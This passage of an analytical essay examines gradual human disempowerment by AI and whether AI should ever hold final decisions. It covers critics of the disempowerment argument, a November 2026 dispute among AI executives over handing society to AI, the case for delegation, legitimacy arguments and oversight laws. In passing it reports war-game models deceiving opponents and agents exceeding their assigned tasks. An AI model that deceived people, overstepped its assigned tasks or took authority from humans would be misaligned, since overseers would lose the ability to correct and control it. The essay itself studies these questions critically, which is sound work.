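Losses of income and political influence could prevent recovery by reinforcing each other. People with less income have less political influence, which makes it harder to win back income. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest, which would take away revolution as a last resort. But other developments would help recovery. Rulers quarrel and look for popular support, automated systems fail in ways that discredit them, and AI could help citizens organise as well as help the police watch them.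 Nobody knows whether the obstacles to recovery would outweigh these developments over centuries.

The loss would also have to be worldwide. A country that kept people in charge would preserve their skills and show other countries that it could be done. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind, and that most power would end up with the states whose citizens had the least power. That is plausible for great powers, but some small countries might opt out and keep their independence.

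Premise 4 is therefore the weakest of the five. Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent", but they show only how it could begin and why it might be hard to undo. They also believe that people can still intervene.

A weak premise is not a false one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, shift the burden of proof in the wider debate by asking optimists how humanity would survive extremely powerful AI. They discuss four answers:

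- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- The machines have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

They find serious difficulties with each. A ban, for example, would have to hold for thousands of years while every country had a reason to break it. Similarly, anyone who expects people to regain control should be able to say who would do it and what leverage they would have once nobody needed their work.

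### Diminished but alive

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits thinks the catastrophic scenarios distract from a less dramatic loss. His 2023 essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, calls the danger "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People who leave hiring and lending to algorithms get less practice at making these judgements and get worse at them. Recommendation systems make people less likely to discover an unfamiliar place or person by happy accident. Chatbots that write students' essays deprive teachers of an important way to teach critical thinking. He writes that humanity will survive all this but live a poorer life.

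Eisikovits also dismissed catastrophe on grounds that are now out of date. He wrote that AI carried out specific tasks, did not make broad judgements, and was far from able to plan the intermediate goals needed to, say, shut down traffic so that its user could get a restaurant table. Current systems plan long tasks and pursue intermediate goals, and the models in Payne's war games deceived their opponents. Eisikovits added that AI lacked autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do such damage, but that depends on what people connect it to.

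His main point does not depend on these remarks. People lose practice whenever a machine does the work for them, and the better the machine, the more work they are likely to give it. But without these remarks, he loses his reason for confidence that nothing worse will happen.

The two senses of "existential" are also closer than Eisikovits suggests. A catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, can leave everyone alive. Eisikovits closes with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", and Bostrom had already used "whimper" for a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Fewer chance discoveries would not count as existential in Bostrom's sense, and a university can bring back handwritten exams. The losses would have to go much deeper, and people would have to lose the power to reverse them.

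Writers disagree about how deep the loss would have to go to be existential, so premise 5 needs an argument. Cappelen and colleagues count a loss as existential if people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They do not count a loss of political control alone, in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would count that loss if it were permanent, even if everyone was prosperous. If machines governed well for ever and people lived long, pleasant lives under them, someone who values self-government only for its results might see no catastrophe, but someone who values it for itself would see an enormous one.

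### The example of the aristocracy

In January 2025 Matthew Barnett posted a similar challenge under Kulveit's forum announcement of the paper. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, yet individual aristocrats' lives did not necessarily get worse, and most other people gained. He argued that humans could likewise own property and trade with AI systems to the benefit of both. He also thinks AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight.

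David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads.

The two readings are compatible because there are two kinds of power, which Bales calls "power over" and "power to" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. An earl in 1900 had less power over his tenants than his great-grandfather had, but he had the power to cross the country by train and have an operation under anaesthetic.

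People can become much richer even as their share of the world's wealth collapses. Suppose people own 90 per cent of that wealth and AI systems control the rest. If human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' wealth by 6 per cent, then after a century people are 19 times as rich but own only a third of the total. After two centuries they are about 370 times as rich and own less than 3 per cent.

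Barnett can cite the 370 as evidence, and Duvenaud the 3. But being 370 times as rich helps little if much richer bidders want the same land. People also keep their property only as long as those with power respect their right to it. English aristocrats generally kept their legal rights, whereas Russian ones lost their estates after the revolution of 1917. So people who lose power may not be harmed, but whether they are depends largely on others.

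The word "disempowerment" can obscure this difference. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objects that a writer can show that some outcome in a broad range is possible and then imply that it is bad, even though the range includes good outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid this problem by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment, but they regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

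*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges that view, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that an AI that shared their aims might govern better. Its author guesses that the risks Kulveit describes are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess has some support, because a small group that used AI to seize power would have a motive to keep everyone else from recovering it.

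### Doubts about the warning itself

Some critics ask who benefits from talk of extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions on which advanced AI depends. Many treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the idea of general AI to raise their value, and that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from present harms such as the policing of vulnerable groups.

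Critics are right that much of that literature leaves out politics. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it have a motive for doing so, and companies can also profit from playing risks down. The criticism applies most to the decisive route. It applies less to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss wages, lobbying and rivalry between states at length, and whose conclusions would be inconvenient for most AI companies. On Kasirzadeh's account, governments have an additional reason to deal with present harms, because those are the harms that accumulate.

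Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the idea of general AI is mistaken. In *The Myth of AGI*, a version of which appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he attributes predictions of doom to three related fallacies. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) describes two of them. One is to credit machines with human-like desires and an urge to preserve themselves. The other is to assume that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

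Mueller is right that calculating well does not by itself confer power. A program that works out the best way to run a port still needs someone to give it control of the cranes. In the gradual account, however, the port's owners do give it control, because it runs the port more cheaply. The program does not need desires for this to happen. Nor does it need general intelligence, since separate programs for shipping, lending and legal work could together displace the people who did those jobs. Mueller's institute also warns that fear of general AI could lead to centralised control of the digital economy. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about disempowerment, because ordinary people could lose influence to a regulator too.

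Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, accepts that AI might destroy humanity but attributes the danger to human misuse. He argues that AI has instrumental rationality but lacks value rationality, so it remains a tool, essentially no different from a stone axe. Some of his supporting claims are outdated, such as his claim that AI cannot truly innovate. A machine can also replace people without having values, as when an employer who only wants the accounts done replaces a bookkeeper with a program.

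The danger is also broader than misuse. In Kulveit's account, the harm comes from all firms using their systems at once, even if each firm uses them as the makers intended and no user is malicious or careless.

Xie ends with a letter that the psychologist Haim Ginott published in a book for teachers. The writer, a concentration camp survivor, had seen gas chambers built by learned engineers and children poisoned by educated physicians. Xie takes this as a warning against technical skill without values. But the engineers and physicians were human beings who were fully able to ask whether their work served a good end, and keeping people in charge of a decision protects nobody if they do not ask that question.

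## Should people ever give AI the final decision?

People who have the power to decide can use it to do terrible things, so it is reasonable to ask whether a machine that decided better should make the final decision. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about this in public.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI published Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave at Harvard. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, though he writes that the views are his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), the consensus is an assumption in the AI industry that machines will surpass people and increasingly control governments and companies. Ball said people share it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good,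 and that he despised it. He argued that someone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's systems to put far more people out of work than they have. That is fair evidence that AI has been slow to displace workers, but the systems are still improving. Ball admitted that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

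Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." As Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also called it "lazy thinking" to treat such a system as inevitable.

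On 25 November the news site Axios connected the argument with Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had told the *New York Times* that AI should take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains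 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question with old arguments about autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). An autocrat may decide faster, but in his view that does not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). His view was mixed on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, though he thought it would often save lives. He accepted that AI should perhaps not build its own successors too autonomously.

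Castro reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had used almost the same words at a conference that month, calling a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei, Altman and Wang hold nearly the same public position on whether machines should govern.

When a machine rejects a woman's benefit claim, she loses the chance to put her case to a person with the authority to decide it. She can still make her own choices, so "free will" was a misleading name for the dispute.

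Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI, and outsiders cannot establish what he privately thinks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer his support from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he knows of. Axios had also quoted an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company fully approved it.

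The idea has supporters. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours a handover. Her estimate is not based on a poll, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay.

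### Who gains from saying it?

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Altman and Ball work for Anthropic's main competitor, and Wang's employer competes with both companies. Promising human control makes a rival look reckless. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the Axios report was largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Amodei needed to reassure investors, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares were slipping, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. All three companies also stand to earn more as customers let their systems do more.

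These interests are a reason to look at products as well as statements, though they do not make anyone's argument wrong. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and so also has products to sell, agreed with him on this.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call human control the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed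 each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Downes reports that the proposal refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. In its usual sense, perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If *p* is always 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If *p* is always 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A limit on perplexity could slow the growth of a model's abilities, but it would not limit which decisions people hand over, since they can hand them to much simpler systems such as Robodebt, which required only division.

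### The case for delegation

If a system demonstrably saves more lives than the people it would replace, more people will die if it is refused, and those who refuse it owe the victims an explanation. Supporters of delegation usually give the example of self-driving cars. If human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country and machines would kill 2,000 over the same distance, 8,000 more people die for every year of delay. Requiring a person to supervise each car and overrule it might lose some of the benefit, since a person and a better-performing machine together tend to do worse than the machine alone.

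Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but others can check the police reports and insurance claims that follow crashes.

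Demonstrating that a system makes fewer fatal errors than people can take a great many trials, however. If a system makes a fatal error with probability *p* on each occasion, the probability that it makes none on *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no more deadly. A large company can drive that far, but showing in the same way that a system misjudges fewer than one military crisis in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crises without a mistake. The argument from lives saved works best for decisions that recur constantly and have results everyone can count.

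A passenger in a self-driving car also chooses where to go. She would object if the car took her to a clinic because it had calculated, even correctly, that she needed a check-up. Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing reflects this difference between driving her and choosing her destination, and it is clear enough for cars.

The difference between giving machines a task and letting them govern is much less clear in a government office. Calculating a debt looks like a task, yet Robodebt used that calculation to demand money from half a million people. A ministry could automate the assessment of claims, payments, debt recovery and appeals in turn. Each step would look like a task, but by the end machines would be governing the claimants, though no minister had proposed it.

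Knowing that a decision is life-critical also doesn't settle whether AI should have the final say. A program that adjusts a ventilator from minute to minute makes such decisions, and so does one that chooses which of two patients gets the only ventilator. The doctors and both patients agree on what the first program should achieve, but the second has to put one patient's life ahead of the other's.

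### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund stated the main objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop drinking, but this does not entitle her to lock up his wine. Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave graduates extra votes because they know more, others could object that graduates may share unidentified biases whose harm could outweigh the benefit of their knowledge.

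Choosing a machine to rule raises the same difficulty. In an essay that Teslo quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right aims. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. If the engineers who built the system certified it, everyone else would have to accept their judgement as well as the machine's.

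Defenders of giving AI the final decision can answer that good results matter more than who produces them. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador with a kind owner is well fed and sees a vet, but the owner decides whether it has puppies. Anyone who finds that future unattractive even with a kind owner thinks that something besides good results matters.

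Estlund thinks accuracy matters. If only fairness mattered, he points out, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin. He also describes a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has never agreed to obey, but Estlund thinks refusing would be wrong, and that the attendant therefore has authority over him. Supporters of delegation could argue the same for a machine that could work out how to stop an epidemic. The comparison is strongest while the emergency lasts and anyone can see what needs doing, because the crash would not give the attendant permanent authority over the passengers' lives.

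John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is his word for a system of government in which algorithms structure the decisions. He was concerned that such systems collect people's data without their knowledge or consent, and that people cannot follow the reasoning behind the decisions. On this view, a procedure may produce good decisions and still lack legitimacy because the people it binds can neither take part in it nor understand it. Danaher doubted that people could successfully resist such systems, or accommodate them through human review or technology that improves people's own understanding.

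His argument needs some qualification, because most citizens accept a central bank's authority though few understand how it sets interest rates. But parliament wrote the bank's mandate and can change the law, and the bank's governor gives reasons in public and leaves after a fixed term. A machine's authority might also be legitimate under similar conditions.

### Consent, reasons and the power to take it back

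A person can consent only to her own risks. A patient can agree to let a surgical robot operate on her, but not on the patient in the next bed. Decisions that bind everybody need consent through some public procedure. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have no shares to protect, but people who disliked its conclusions could still ask who had given it authority over them, so it would probably need the backing of elected parliaments.

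Public reasons are reasons that the people affected can understand and challenge. A language model can supply such reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. This mismatch matters less when someone wants to know whether a single decision is justified, because people can assess the stated reasons on their merits. Appeal courts do this with judges, who also have hidden motives. The mismatch matters more when people use the stated reasons to predict later decisions. If the stated reason for refusing a claim is missing payslips, but the claimant's postcode decided the outcome, a claimant in another postcode who also lacks payslips may get a different answer. An auditor can test for this by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in the postcode.

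The ability to revoke the machine's authority is the hardest condition to maintain. Suppose an agency has 1,000 trained caseworkers, hands their work to a machine and replaces nobody who leaves. If a tenth of them leave each year, 349 remain after ten years and 122 after twenty. If parliament then decides to take the work back, and each remaining caseworker can train two new ones a year, the agency needs one year to get back to 1,000 if it starts after ten years, and two if it starts after twenty. This is optimistic, because it assumes that people who have not decided a case for years still know how. Even so, pensions have to be paid every month, so the machine would go on deciding cases for up to two years after parliament had voted to replace it.

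The agency could avoid this by having people decide a random tenth of the cases throughout, which would preserve their skills and let the agency keep comparing them with the machine. But if the machine gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and people get 5 per cent wrong, sending them 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 cases a year means 300 extra mistakes. In a benefits office that may be acceptable for the sake of being able to change course, provided that appeals are quick. In an emergency ward the extra mistakes could cause deaths, and patients could reasonably refuse to accept that risk just to keep the hospital from depending on the machine.

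People must also understand enough to know when to revoke the AI's authority. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament in that position could still legally dismiss the machine but would not be able to tell whether it should.

### Four attempts to keep people in charge

Two European laws, a company's draft code and a prime minister's proposal all try to preserve human control, but they ask for different things.

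| Rule | What a person must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Article 22, GDPR | Obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision | In force since 2018 |
| Microsoft's draft code | Shut the model down, even in the middle of a task | Draft, not yet used in training |
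| Andy Burnham's proposal | Keep control of AI, in ways that governments have still to negotiate | Aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk, including many that assess benefit claims or job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the overseers must keep the danger of automation bias in mind. When a system identifies someone remotely by face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, so nobody can say yet how well Article 14 works. It sets no minimum time for a review, so an official with 90 seconds per case might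 have every power it describes but no time to use them. The Act exempts military systems.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and where a law allows it. The contract and consent exceptions come with a right to human intervention. Because the rule says "solely", organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer who changes nothing. Courts have resisted this. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of some decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. The drivers won by going to court, but people wrongly told they owe a few hundred euros seldom do that.

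Microsoft's draft, which THE Journal described in September 2026, places its duties on the model. It ranks human control above capability and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes similar requirements. Such rules could work faster than any official, but only if training makes models obey them reliably, and models have often done things that they themselves described as harmful. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) cites an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. According to The Harvard Crimson, they were OpenAI's test agents.

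Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. An international agreement could reduce the pressure on a country to delegate decisions to AI because its rivals do, which none of the other three rules can do. But "control" could mean anything from examining each decision to being able to switch the system off, and governments may find it easy to sign a text that does not say which.

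The evidence suggests that a formal right to intervene is not enough. Cigna's doctors could reject a computer's denials but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Dutch official could overrule a risk score but did not know what had produced it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require an agency to produce evidence, before it adopts a system, that its staff can catch the errors. An agency could test this by planting known mistakes among the files and counting how many its staff correct.

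Green's requirement would help more than another right on paper, and Ball has a similar worry about constitutions. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits that do not restrain real power, and warns that people can lose their agency while they still vote. One of his principles is that any high-stakes action by an AI system that affects bystanders must be traceable to a responsible person or human-controlled organisation. Tracing the action would help after the harm, but would not give the responsible person time to prevent it.

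### Sorting the decisions

Whether AI should have the final decision depends on the kind of decision. Four differences between decisions matter most, and they affect both the case for delegation and the argument from legitimacy.

| Decision | Do people agree on a good outcome? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Time available | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking to avoid a crash | Yes | No | Less than a second | Passengers and others on the road |
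| Selecting tax returns for an audit | Largely | Yes, if the audit is fair | Weeks | The taxpayer |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Only in part | Future days, not past ones | Hours | The defendant or a later victim |
| Bombing a suspected militant | No | No | Minutes to days | The target and people nearby |
| Launching nuclear weapons | No | No | Minutes, or longer if policy allows | Potentially everybody |

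Before people give AI the final decision, they need to agree on the outcome they want, because otherwise nobody can show that the machine decides better. Everyone on the road wants the car to stop in time, so a good braking system should have the final decision. A bail model can predict missed court dates better than a judge, but people disagree about how many missed dates it must prevent to justify jailing an innocent man for a month. Legislators should settle that question in public, and a judge who departs from the resulting policy should explain why.

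A reversible decision is safer to delegate, but only if somebody will actually reverse it. Robodebt's debts could in principle be reversed from the first letter, but the government took about four years to stop averaging incomes, and some recipients had died by then. It is therefore useful to ask how long a wrong decision would last and what it would do to the person in the meantime.

Lack of time is a reason to let a machine decide only when people cannot extend the deadline. A driver cannot get more time to react when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. In a nuclear crisis, however, much of the deadline comes from policy. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning of attack was true and still retaliate, so its leaders have no good reason to let a computer launch on the warning. Armies likewise create some of their own time pressure when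 they choose how many targets to strike in a day.

The people a decision could harm have the strongest claim to a say in whether AI makes it. A man who trusts an experimental AI with his own savings risks mainly his own money, so others can leave that choice to him. A family living next door to a suspected militant could be harmed by a strike on him, but gains nothing from a faster strike and has no vote in the country that orders it. A person with enough time and evidence to refuse should decide whether to strike and answer for that decision, even if software has a better average record, because the family has nobody else to hold to account.

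The criteria can give different answers for different decisions within the same service. An ambulance district could let a program choose which crew answers each call, because seconds count and everyone wants the nearest available crew to go. But the council has months to decide how long the village may have to wait, townspeople and villagers disagree about it, and the villagers bear most of the harm if the council gets it wrong. The council should therefore make that decision itself, at a meeting the villagers can attend.
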